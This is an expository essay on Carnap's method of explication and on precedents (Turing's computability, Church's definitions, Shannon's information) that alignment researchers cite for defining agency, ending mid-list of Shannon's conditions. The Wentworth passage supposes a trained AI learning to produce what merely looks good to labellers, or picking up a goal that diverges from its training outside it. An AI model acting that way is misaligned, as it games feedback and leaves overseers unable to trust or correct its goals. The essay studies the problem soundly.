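# Carnapian explication and the historical cases cited as precedents for defining agency

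## Explication, deconfusion and the argument from past successes

Explication means replacing a vague concept with a precise one for stated purposes. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) introduced the term in a 1945 article on probability and treated the method most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the vague concept the *explicandum* and its precise replacement the *explicatum*. Scientists had been doing this long before the method had a name. For example, chemists use the concept of sodium chloride in place of the everyday concept of salt. Philosophers now often discuss the method as "conceptual engineering" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Methodology* supplement on Carnap).

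AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some alignment researchers want a precise concept of agency, the property of acting in pursuit of goals, in a person, animal or machine, and they don't think they have one yet. To show that this aim is realistic, they point to computation, probability, information and other once-vague notions that mathematicians later made exact. How far these cases support them depends first on what counts as successfully replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and Carnap's account of explication supplies a standard.

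### From fish to piscis

Carnap's best-known example comes from zoology. The everyday word "fish" once meant, roughly, an animal that lives in water, so it included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called by the Latin word *piscis* to keep the two apart. A *piscis* is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life, which excludes whales and seals.

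Carnap held that zoologists changed a rule of language when they replaced the everyday concept of fish with piscis, though facts they had discovered motivated the change. They did not discover that whales had never been fish, because people who called a whale a fish were right, given what the word then meant. Zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales and seals. They chose piscis because the animals it covers share many properties, so zoologists can state far more general truths about them than about animals that live in water, which have little else in common.

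Carnap held that nobody can show an explication to be right or wrong, since the choice is partly a convention. Someone who asks for the product of 3 and 5 has an exact question, but someone who asks for an explication starts from an inexact concept and wants an exact one to replace it. We can sensibly ask whether a proposed explicatum is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. This leaves explication open to Peter Strawson's objection that it merely changes the subject.

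Although the explicandum is inexact, Carnap wanted it clarified informally before anyone constructed a replacement, with examples of which uses are meant and which are not. Someone looking for an explication of "true", for instance, should say that she means the word as it applies to statements and reports, not as in "true friend" or "true democracy". The clarification is good enough when a listener can correctly predict how the speaker would apply the word in most simple cases. Carnap thought that philosophers very often skipped this step and tried to answer questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is life?" before checking that they were clear enough. Someone who asks "What is agency?" without saying whether the word should cover thermostats, bacteria and companies risks the same mistake.

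### The four criteria

Carnap named four requirements that a good explicatum meets to a sufficient degree: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He arrived at them by looking at concepts that had already proved useful in science, so they reasonably describe successful explications but don't show how often attempts succeed.

Similarity means that people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum. Carnap deliberately made this requirement weak, adding that "considerable differences are permitted". *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) draws from his remarks one way to judge similarity, which is to compare the things that fall under each concept. An explicatum may overgenerate, by including things the old concept excluded,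 or undergenerate, by excluding things the old concept included. Piscis undergenerates with respect to fish. The standard first-order axioms of arithmetic overgenerate, because structures quite unlike the ordinary whole numbers also satisfy them. Some overlap has to remain, or there would be no reason to call the new concept a replacement for this old one in particular.

Exactness requires that the rules for using the explicatum be stated precisely, for example as a definition, and that they connect the new concept to a system of other scientific concepts. The rules should settle cases that the old usage left open, and do so in terms that are themselves clear. They need not include a formula, and the rules for piscis have none. Exactness also comes in degrees, so an explicatum can become the explicandum of a further explication. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace such a chain from the debating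 practices of Plato's Academy to Aristotle's informal definition of a deductive argument, then to his formal system of syllogisms, and finally to modern reconstructions of that system in symbolic logic. The concept became more exact at every step, but the first two steps also narrowed it. Aristotle's definition left out arguments from induction, analogy and example, which the debaters had used freely, and his formal system covers only arguments whose two premises and conclusion have forms such as "All A is B".

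Carnap insisted that a formal system alone is not an explication. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic use three undefined terms, "0", "number" and "successor", and one can derive the ordinary formulas of arithmetic from these axioms. But infinitely many different structures satisfy the axioms, and the axioms do not determine what "5" means in a sentence about the number of fingers on someone's right hand. Gottlob Frege, and later Bertrand Russell, supplied that interpretation by defining the number words in logical terms. Carnap found it surprising that this came so late and was so hard, since every child uses the words correctly. He was responding to writers who believed they had explicated probability once they had written down axioms for it. Likewise, theorems about a mathematical object called an "agent" do not explicate agency until someone says which things in the world the object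 is supposed to represent.

Fruitfulness, for Carnap, is usefulness in stating many universal truths, which are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. It takes longer to judge than the other criteria because it depends on what people go on to find or prove with the concept. When zoologists adopted piscis, they were relying on an expectation that it would be fruitful. Carnap gave little more detail. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, takes him to mean that the explicatum permits generalizations without exceptions. Dutilh Novaes and Reck read the idea more broadly, as the capacity to deliver results that the explicandum could not have delivered, or could have delivered only with much more difficulty. On their reading, fruitfulness is in tension with similarity, since the new knowledge comes from where the two concepts differ.

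Simplicity is the least important of Carnap's four criteria. He measured it first by how simple the form of a concept's definition is, and second by how simple the forms of the laws connecting it with other concepts are. He observed that scientists introduce many complicated concepts because they are useful. Simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

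All four judgements are relative to a purpose. Maher makes this explicit when he asks only that the explicatum can stand in for the explicandum "for some envisaged purposes". One vague concept may therefore have several good explicata, each suited to a different purpose, and an attempt to explicate agency might reasonably end with more than one definition.

### Warm, warmer, temperature

Carnap sorted scientific concepts into three kinds. A classificatory concept, such as *warm*, divides things into a few mutually exclusive groups. A comparative concept, such as *warmer than*, orders things by more and less without using numbers. A quantitative concept, such as *temperature*, assigns numerical values. He thought quantitative concepts were the most powerful because they allow the most detailed descriptions and the most comprehensive laws. He imagined language developing through these kinds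 of concept in that order, but admitted that real history does not always follow it.

Carnap's example of temperature shows that the similarity requirement can be loose. If temperature is to explicate *warmer than*, then in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature must be higher. Carnap supposed that he entered a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold outside. The room feels warmer on the second visit, though the thermometer reads the same. People conclude that they were mistaken about the room, not that temperature is a bad concept. They now let the scientific concept overrule the sensation from which it grew. Two bodies that feel equally warm may also differ in temperature, and here too people trust the thermometer. One could define a concept, temperature*, that always has the same value for things that feel equally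 warm. It would be closer to the explicandum, but its definition and the laws containing it would be more complicated.

Carnap then imagined physicists who could see mercury expand and contract but could not measure how much. They could still define *warmer than* exactly, by the expansion of the mercury, and this comparative concept would be the best explicatum available. If instead they could measure the expansion and assign numbers but never found an important law involving the numbers, they would have an exact quantitative concept but would drop it as unfruitful. Carnap reported that this happens in psychology, where researchers had defined quantities by precisely described tests and later abandoned them because the laws they hoped for did not turn up.

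Both variations apply to agency. "Agent" is a classificatory word, but some researchers prefer to speak of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's pursuit of a goal explains its behaviour. This notion is already comparative and is becoming quantitative. A measure of goal-directedness could be exact and still be discarded, as the psychological quantities were.

### Deconfusion

Alignment researchers seldom speak of explication. They use the word *deconfusion*, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematical theory of safe AI in the 2010s. MIRI's 2018 research update informally defines deconfusing a topic as making it possible to think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (Soares 2018). The *Deconfusion* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work appears, records both a narrow use of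 the word, for this branch of alignment research, and a broad one, for any subject.

Soares's first illustration is infinity. At ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700, not because he had become a better mathematician than the best of that time. Once someone has worked out such concepts, other people can learn them quickly.

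Deconfusion overlaps with explication but has a different result. Explication produces a concept with rules for its use that anyone can inspect, while deconfusion leaves people able to think clearly about a topic. A new definition is only one way to achieve that, since people may instead realize that their question was confused. Deconfusion is also harder to judge from outside. Soares conceded that, for the moment, people had to recognize the deconfusion in MIRI's results mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations, so most of the evidence for what Carnap called fruitfulness was still to come.

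### Why some researchers want agency defined

Soares had given the fullest case for working on foundations three years earlier. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) proposed looking for problems that would remain unsolved even if they were far easier than they really are. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter that is meant to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. With unlimited computing power, programmers know in principle how to build a system that maximizes a score. It treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about where the score comes from, discards those that conflict with its observations, and takes the actions that the remaining hypotheses, weighted by simplicity, predict will score highest. The box that issues the score has to be indestructible, or the best plan may be to break it open. The diamond task provides no score, so the system would have to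 find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this even by brute force, which suggested to him that some concepts were missing and that more computing power would not supply them.

Soares compared the situation to Edgar Allan Poe's in 1836, when Poe argued that no machine could play chess because the moves of a calculating machine follow one another by necessity and moves in chess do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of possible games. It took another forty-six years for a practical program to beat the world champion, and that program did not search the whole tree. Soares still thought that a programmer with only Poe's understanding would not have been ready to start.

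The 2018 update applied the point more directly to agency. By then MIRI had spent some years on what it called embedded agency, the formal description of reasoners that are smaller than their environment, have no sharp boundary with it and must reason about themselves. Soares wrote that if someone pressed him on what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He also thought that developers could build very capable AI without clear versions of these concepts, because evolution had produced human intelligence with no concepts at all. But evolution selected for reproductive success, and the humans it produced invented birth control. To give an AI system the goals they chose for it, he argued, developers would need to understand what they were doing far better than evolution did.

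John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the most direct argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimize for it. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then switched to rewarding total weight and got lumps of steel. An AI system that humans train by labelling outcomes as good or bad faces the same problem in two ways. It may learn to produce what looks good to the labellers, or it may pick up a goal that agrees with the labels during training and diverges from them elsewhere. Detecting the second failure by inspecting the system would require definitions of "goal" and "optimizer" precise enough to recognize either in a trained machine. Wentworth calls a definition of the necessary quality a True Name,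 meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended when something optimizes hard against it. He says that people who look for the True Name of an agent soon end up looking for the True Names of its components, including optimization, goals, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals.

The standard for a True Name is stricter than Carnap's in one respect. Carnap asked an explication to agree with most past uses of a concept and accepted that it would not fit the rest. A True Name has to match what people intend in cases nobody has yet met, which a powerful system may have sought out because the formula and the intention differ there. Wentworth's test is a proof, together with empirical evidence, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people intuitively expect of the concept.

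He grants that some practices work without a formal account. Competitive markets and reputation produced decent nails long before economists had formal models of either, and the one-time pad, a method of encryption, was obviously secure before anybody proved it. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption wrong, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously, because they could not tell which parts mattered.

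### Who cites which precedent

The three statements draw on different episodes. In 2015 Soares cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church for the theory of computation, Andrey Kolmogorov for probability, and Shannon for chess. He did not mention Shannon's better-known theory of information in that passage. Soares thought probability an especially good analogy, because philosophers and mathematicians had reasoned themselves into paradoxes about uncertainty for centuries before Kolmogorov and others gave the subject a firm foundation.

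Besides infinity, the 2018 update cites James Clerk Maxwell, who condensed hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes and diagrams on electromagnetism into three lines, and Archimedes, who could do useful work in both branches of calculus some two thousand years before people could simply teach it to each other. A footnote adds Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, Lagrange and Hamilton's reworking of Newton's mechanics, the slow acceptance of complex numbers, and the formal foundations of mathematics. Wentworth cites only mutual information, a measure from Shannon's theory. If a designer ensures that a device's stray radio signal has zero mutual information with its internal signals, no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

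None of these lists includes Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causation, although it is recent and close to the subject. Wentworth counts counterfactuals, which are central to Pearl's work, among the notions that still need a True Name. Causation nevertheless belongs among the precedents, because it is hard to see how one could say that a system acts for a goal without saying what it would have done in other circumstances.

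The claims also differ in strength. Wentworth wants to refute people who think every formal measure is bound to be an imperfect proxy, so he needs only one good counterexample. He adds that finding True Names is a rare skill. The 2018 update claims that the history of science is "full of instances" in which researchers held roughly correct intuitions for a long time before anyone formalized them. Soares made a claim about the rate of success in 2015, when he wrote that humanity has a "reasonably good track record" of building theoretical foundations decades in advance, "when we put sufficient effort into it".

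### The argument in five premises

None of the three writes the inference out in full. As an argument that agency can be made precise and that alignment researchers should try, it needs five premises:

1. People have made vague concepts precise.
2. The precision was fruitful.
3. The cases that proponents cite are a fair sample of the attempts.
4. Agency resembles those cases in what made them succeed.
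5. Researchers can make agency precise in time to matter for alignment.

In this argument from precedent, the first premise depends on Carnap's criteria of similarity and exactness, because it is false of any case in which the precise concept replaced something other than the vague one people cared about. The second premise depends on his criterion of fruitfulness. Together the premises imply only Wentworth's conclusion that such a thing is possible.

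The third premise moves from the claim that such attempts can succeed to a claim about how often they do. Estimating that rate from a list that omits failures is survivorship bias, and people remember Kolmogorov more readily than those who failed at comparable tasks. Soares's condition of sufficient effort also makes the premise hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on too little effort.

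The fourth premise requires an explanation of why the past successes succeeded. Soares and his colleagues suggest a long history of paradox in the case of probability, and a stock of mostly correct intuitions in the cases of Faraday and Archimedes. A defender of the argument would have to show that agency has one of these features, or some other feature that explains the successes. The fifth premise is independent of the rest. Some two thousand years passed between Archimedes' methods and the calculus, whereas Soares wrote in 2018 that the understanding has to reach the people who need it before they build an AI system with general intelligence.

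## Computability: Turing's analysis of effective calculation

The theory of computation is probably the strongest of the precedents. Before 1936 mathematicians could recognize a calculation that a person can do by rote but could not define one. By the end of 1937 they had several provably equivalent definitions, and the argument for one of them convinced Kurt Gödel, who had rejected the others.

The vague notion is that of an effective method, or mechanical procedure. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps when followed without error, can in principle be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. The conditions are still inexact because they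 leave "ingenuity" undefined.

For most purposes the gap did no harm. Someone who finds a method can write it down, and others can see that following it takes no ingenuity. Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays did this with their procedure for testing formulas of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The gap matters when someone suspects that there is no method, because proving this requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

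In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic (propositional logic plus "every" and "some") is provable, and they expected one to exist. G. H. Hardy and John von Neumann doubted it, but neither could have proved that there was no such method without first knowing exactly what counts as one.

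### What a clerk can do

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote, and businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked which features of a human computer are essential to calculation and which, such as the need to eat and sleep, are not.

In Turing's analysis, a clerk calculates by writing symbols on paper, which one may imagine as divided into squares with at most one symbol in each. She uses only finitely many kinds of symbol, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike for her to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and when she looks elsewhere, the new squares lie within a limited distance of the old ones. She can change a symbol only while looking at it. The symbols in view and her state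 of mind together determine what she does next. Only finitely many states of mind matter, because infinitely many would again include some too alike to keep distinct. Turing added that a clerk who needs a more complicated state of mind can write more on the paper instead. Her work consists of elementary steps. In each step she changes at most one symbol or shifts her gaze, and she may also change her state of mind.

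Turing then defined a machine modeled on the clerk. It uses a tape divided into squares instead of a sheet of paper, since he thought calculation did not need two dimensions. A scanner that views a fixed number of squares and moves a limited distance replaces the clerk's eye, and finitely many internal settings replace her states of mind. A finite table lists what the machine prints, where it moves and which setting it enters next for every combination of setting and symbols in view. This machine can do the work of any clerk who fits the description. A simpler machine, which views and moves one square at a time, can imitate it by taking several small steps for each large one. Alonzo Church later named the simpler device the Turing machine.

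The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a clerk could find by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a clerk can follow a machine's table by rote.

Turing argued that the analysis can do without states of mind, because the clerk could work from a note of instructions that tells her how to carry out one step and write the next note. This replies to the objection that a human state of mind could do more than a setting of levers and wheels. The finiteness assumption also gives a reply, because if there are finitely many states of mind and finitely many symbols in view, a finite table covers everything the clerk might do, however remarkable those states are.

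Other steps are more open to doubt. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, thought Turing moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to one-dimensional tape. Gödel later complained that Turing had ignored that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. That may be true of mathematicians, but it is harder to see how such growth could help a clerk whose instructions are fixed from the start.

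### Church's definitions and Gödel's doubts

Church published a few months before Turing and offered two definitions of effective calculability. One uses the lambda calculus, a notation in which one calculates only by repeated substitution. A function is *lambda-definable* if one can obtain its values this way. The other uses *recursive* functions, whose values follow from a system of equations. For example, the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 determine every sum by counting. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions of positive integers. Church took this agreement as evidence that the definitions captured the intuitive notion, and he proposed to define an effectively calculable function as a recursive one.

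Gödel had worked with a general concept of recursion in 1934, but he was not convinced that it covered every case, and he called Church's proposal to use lambda-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He had reason to be cautious, because for some time in the 1920s mathematicians had thought that the *primitive recursive* functions, which are defined by a simpler kind of equation, included everything that a person can compute. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a clerk could calculate but that is not primitive recursive. So a natural class of functions can contain every example tried so far and still be too small.

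Church also argued directly that effectively calculable functions are recursive, but his argument had a gap. He supposed that someone who calculates a function effectively could derive each of its values step by step in a system of logic, whose rules must be effective. He interpreted this to mean that each rule is recursive, and concluded that the whole function is recursive too. The logician Wilfried Sieg called this interpretation the "stumbling block", because Church assumed about single steps roughly what he wanted to establish about whole calculations. Turing did not need the assumption, since he had worked out what a single step can be.

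Gödel probably accepted Turing's definition as correct "beyond any doubt" because Turing had analysed what calculation involves, though the definition covers the same functions as Church's. Turing proved the equivalence soon after learning of Church's work, so Church had chosen the right class without a good reason for thinking it was right. Church conceded that Turing's version makes the link with the ordinary notion "evident immediately". Emil Post, who had independently reached an analysis much like Turing's, objected that Church had disguised a hypothesis as a definition and so hidden the need to keep testing it. Similarly, a proposed formula for agency could be correct for years before anyone could tell, if its author had not also analysed what agents do.

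### The halting problem

Since a machine's table is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols and give it to another machine as input. Turing used this to describe a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine given its table. Using tables as input also allows a short proof that some problems have no mechanical solution. The best-known is the halting problem of determining whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu 2024) gives the usual proof, which runs as follows.

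1. Suppose that there is a tester, a program that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program would stop.
2. Write a new program, q, that takes a program p as its input and runs the tester to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the tester reports that p would stop, q enters an endless loop. If the tester reports that p would run forever, q stops at once.
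4. Now run q on its own text. If the tester reports that q stops, q loops forever, and if the tester reports that q runs forever, q stops.

The tester is wrong about q in either case, so no such tester exists.

Many authors credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, but as Hamkins and Nenu point out, that proof is not in his paper. He designed his machines to print the digits of a number forever, so they never stop. He first proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary program will print infinitely many digits. He then used this result to prove that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print the symbol 0. This printing problem is almost the same as the halting problem, since one can treat printing a special symbol as the signal to stop. Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting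 problem" in 1958.

Turing used the printing problem to settle Hilbert's question. Hamkins and Nenu's modern version uses the standard axioms of arithmetic. If a program prints 0, its run up to that point is finite and can be written out as a proof from the axioms that it prints 0. If the program never prints 0, the axioms do not imply that it does, because they are true of the ordinary numbers. So the program prints 0 exactly when there is a proof that it does, and a machine that could decide whether any given formula is provable could also solve the printing problem.

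Strictly, this theorem is about Turing machines, whereas Hilbert had asked about effective methods. The Church-Turing thesis is needed to connect the two. Without it, someone could reply that the effective method Hilbert hoped for might be one that no Turing machine can carry out.

### Definition, hypothesis or theorem

Church called his identification of effective calculability with recursiveness a definition, and Post called it a working hypothesis. Kleene, who introduced the word "thesis" for it, held that nobody could prove it because the notion of effective calculability is vague. On Carnap's view, nobody can show an explication to be right or wrong. Yet it seems someone could refute the Church-Turing thesis by finding a function that a clerk can calculate and a Turing machine cannot, just as Ackermann found a calculable function that is not primitive recursive.

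One solution is to divide the explication into stages. De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, argues that Carnap's two steps are too coarse here, and adds a partly clarified concept between the vague concept and the precise one. In his account, Turing's informal analysis leads to one such concept, "computorability", which concerns what a human calculator can do, and Andrey Kolmogorov's leads to another, "algorithmability", which concerns algorithms in general. Sieg later stated axioms that fit Turing's concept, and Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich stated axioms that fit Kolmogorov's. On this view, which clarification to adopt is a matter of choice, as Carnap held, but once one is adopted, whether Turing machines compute exactly the functions it covers is a matter of fact.

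One can even try to prove that they do, on the model of the *squeezing argument* that Georg Kreisel gave in 1967 for logical validity. *From foundations to applications* (2026) presents it as an argument that the informal and formal concepts of validity apply to exactly the same first-order sentences. If one can derive a sentence in the standard system of rules, it is valid in the informal sense. If it is valid in the informal sense, it is true in every mathematical structure. By Gödel's completeness theorem, one can derive any sentence that is true in every structure. The informal concept therefore lies between two formal ones, derivability and truth in every structure, that apply to the same sentences. Only the first two steps involve the informal concept.

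Turing's reasoning fits the same pattern. Somebody subject to the limits Turing set on sight, symbols and states of mind can calculate any function that a clerk can calculate by rote. A Turing machine can provably compute any such function, and a clerk can calculate anything a Turing machine computes. Gandy therefore said that Turing had "outlined a proof". If the premises are true, the informal concept has a sharp boundary. Gödel thought it always had one, but that mathematicians had not seen it clearly before Turing. A follower of Carnap could reply that the boundary became sharp only when people agreed to ignore how much time and paper a clerk has.

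Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, went further and derived Church's thesis from four postulates. An algorithm passes through a sequence of separate states. Each state is a mathematical structure in which only the relations among the elements matter. A fixed, finite description governs every transition. Only undeniably computable operations are available at the start. They proved from these postulates that any numerical function an algorithm computes is recursive, in a sense that allows a function to have no value at some inputs. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that such a proof convinces only people who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculation correctly, which is another unproved thesis of the same kind. The objection is right, but the proof is still useful because readers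 can examine four modest claims separately, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of them is false.

In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing analysed the concept of a computable function of numbers. Turing machines handle symbols, so the analysis must specify which symbols stand for which numbers, and Rescorla argues that this makes it circular. In a notation where the numeral for n ends in 1 if the nth program halts and in 0 if it does not, a machine could "solve" the halting problem by reading the last digit. The natural way to rule out such a notation is to require that people can calculate with it effectively, but that requirement uses the concept being analysed. The objection resembles Carnap's point that Peano's axioms need an interpretation.

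### Whether agreement is evidence

Independently proposed definitions of computability have repeatedly turned out to be equivalent. Post's string-rewriting systems, register machines, Markov algorithms and others all pick out the same functions as Church's and Turing's definitions. This report calls such agreement *convergence*. Gödel thought it remarkable that computability does not depend on the choice of formalism, since logicians had been able to define concepts such as provability only relative to a given language.

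Kreisel doubted the argument from equivalence, because a proof that several definitions are equivalent implies only that they are right or wrong together. "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" he asked. Elliott Mendelson made the same point more mildly when he called the argument "not conclusive". The worry has some historical basis, since Gödel lectured at Princeton in 1934 and discussed with Church how to define effective calculability, so their proposals were not entirely independent. All the definitions also assume separate symbols and exact rules, and none limits the number of steps. If one of these assumptions misrepresented calculation, every definition could share the mistake.

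The best reply to the worry that the converging definitions share an error is that Turing's analysis provides separate evidence. He reached his definition by studying how clerks compute, without relying on Church's, and gave a reason for each of his main restrictions. Any shared error should show up in those restrictions or the reasons for them. Dershowitz and Gurevich largely agree. They call the argument from equivalence weak, though they grant that it shows the notion to be robust, and they consider Turing's analysis by far the strongest argument for the thesis.

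There is also a mathematical reason why the Turing-computable functions are safer than the primitive recursive ones. Suppose that every function in some class always yields a value, and that a clerk can list instructions for calculating all of them. She can then calculate a new function, whose value at n is one more than the value of the nth listed function at n. This function differs from every function on the list, so the class leaves out a function that she can calculate. The argument shows that the class of primitive recursive functions is too small. It doesn't show this for the Turing-computable functions, because no Turing machine can produce the required list. If one could, a machine could also compute the new function, which would then have to be on the list and differ from itself. Refuting Turing in this way would therefore require a method that no Turing machine could carry out.

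### What the definition leaves out

Turing's clerk has unlimited time and paper, so a function may be computable even if nobody could ever compute it. Bernays observed in 1935 that a number such as 67 to the power 257^729 has no concrete meaning for actual human calculation. The concept of *feasible* calculation therefore needed its own explicatum, usually computation in polynomial time. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some Turing machine can solve it within a number of steps proportional to a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed in 1965 that these are the tractable problems.

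Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, find the explication of feasibility as polynomial time weaker than Turing's explication. They note that neither Cobham nor Edmonds claimed that feasibility *must* mean polynomial time. The usual arguments show that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is convenient and stable. A machine with several tapes can recognize a palindrome in about n steps, while a machine with one tape needs about n², but P is the same for both machines and for every other "reasonable" model. P also has useful closure properties: running one polynomial-time procedure after another, or calling one at every step of another on inputs of similar size, still takes polynomial time. The class of problems solvable in n² steps lacks this property.

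P fits ordinary judgements of feasibility less closely. It includes problems that require n^1000 steps, which nobody could carry out for inputs of any appreciable size. Ladha and colleagues reply that mathematicians construct such problems on purpose, and that for problems of independent interest the exponents tend to fall once someone finds a polynomial method. For linear programming, the task of finding the best solution under linear constraints, the exponent has fallen from about 4 to about 2.4. They acknowledge that this is an observation about research, not a theorem. P also excludes some tasks that seem easy. Computing the nth Fibonacci number takes only repeated addition, but when n is about a billion, a number with thirty binary digits, the answer is some 700 million binary digits long. Specialists in some fields even count reading the whole input as infeasible. People seem to mean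 different things by "feasible" in different settings, and no single class is likely to match all of them.

Turing's analysis also does not cover physical devices in general. A machine might do things that no clerk could, such as changing arbitrarily many symbols at once. In 1980 Gandy stated four axioms for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices, including massively parallel ones, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them. His axioms do not apply to continuous processes. Kreisel suggested in 1970 that a problem about colliding bodies might lead to an analog computation of a non-recursive function, but according to *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) he had neither a precise description of the collisions nor a proof. Even if he was right, the thesis about clerks would stand, because a clerk cannot carry out the collisions with paper and pencil.

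### Carnap's four criteria

Turing's definition meets Carnap's requirement of exactness about as well as any definition could. It settles in principle which functions count as computable, and the equivalence proofs connect it to arithmetic and logic, as Carnap required. It is also simple, and the philosopher Neil Tennant admires its "amazing conceptual economy". Church's definitions are about as simple in form, so simplicity does not explain why Gödel preferred Turing's.

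The concept has been fruitful well beyond the decision problem. Gödel had proved in 1931 that one particular system of mathematics is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Turing's definition let him define a formal system in general, as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas, and so extend the result to every consistent system with enough arithmetic. In 1900, in the tenth of his list of problems, Hilbert had asked for a process to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such process exists. The universal machine is a simplified model of nearly every modern digital computer. The thesis also saves specialists much routine work, because they can describe an algorithm informally and rely on the thesis for the claim that some formal machine carries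 it out. San Mauro examines this habit in *Church-Turing Thesis, in Practice*.

Similarity is harder to judge because it depends on which vague concept one starts from. If the explicandum is what a clerk can calculate by rote, given unlimited time and paper, Turing's definition matches it so closely that nobody has found a generally accepted counterexample. If it is what people can calculate in practice, the definition includes far too much. Turing avoided this ambiguity by choosing an activity that people already performed and could describe step by step. An explication of agency would need a similarly definite starting point.

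## Information: Shannon's measure and the exclusion of meaning

Wentworth's one precedent, mutual information, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's measure of information is about as exact as Turing's definition of computability, but it is much further from the ordinary meaning of the word. People usually think of information as something a person learns from a message, but Shannon's measure doesn't depend on what the message means or whether it is true. Leaving out meaning and truth gave engineers a powerful theory, and philosophers have argued about the omission ever since.

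### From telegraph speed to a logarithm

In *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed*, Nyquist (1924) asked how fast a telegraph line could transmit "intelligence", by which he meant letters and figures. He gave the speed as W = k log m, where m is the number of different current values the sender can use and k is a constant. With four values instead of two, a sender can transmit twice as fast, because one pulse can replace two.

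In *Transmission of Information*, Hartley (1928) wanted a measure of information based on physical rather than psychological considerations. He treated a message as a series of selections, each of which rules out alternatives. In "Apples are red", the first word rules out other fruit and the last rules out other colours. There are s^n possible sequences of n selections from s symbols. Hartley assumed that the information H is proportional to the number of selections, so that H = Kn, where K depends on s. He also assumed that two systems carry equal amounts of information if they allow the same number of sequences. Both assumptions hold only if K is proportional to log s, which gives H = n log s.

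Shannon later justified the logarithm mainly by its convenience. Adding one relay to a group doubles the number of states the group can be in, but engineers want to count it as one more unit of storage, and they expect two punched cards to hold twice as much as one. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. According to the history *Information Theory*, Turing had already used a logarithmic unit, the ban, to measure how much a piece of evidence changed the probability of a hypothesis, such as a setting of the German Enigma cipher machine. One ban of evidence made the hypothesis ten times as likely.

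Hartley's formula was exact and simple, yet little came of it for twenty years. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, recalls that he and Shannon, his colleague at Bell Laboratories, considered Nyquist's narrower work more fruitful. Hartley counted sequences as if all were equally likely, although in English E is far more common than Q, and his measure did not account for noise.

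### Entropy

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes a source that selects a message, a transmitter that turns it into a signal, a channel in which noise may disturb the signal, and a receiver that reconstructs the message. Messages often have meaning, Shannon wrote, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer has to build the system before anyone knows which message will be sent, so it must work for every message the source might select. For this purpose, the engineer needs to know only the possible messages and their probabilities.

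Shannon then looked for a quantity H that measures how uncertain someone is about a choice when she knows only the probabilities of the outcomes. He set three conditions:

1. H varies continuously with the probabilities.
2. If all the outcomes are equally likely, H increases with their number.
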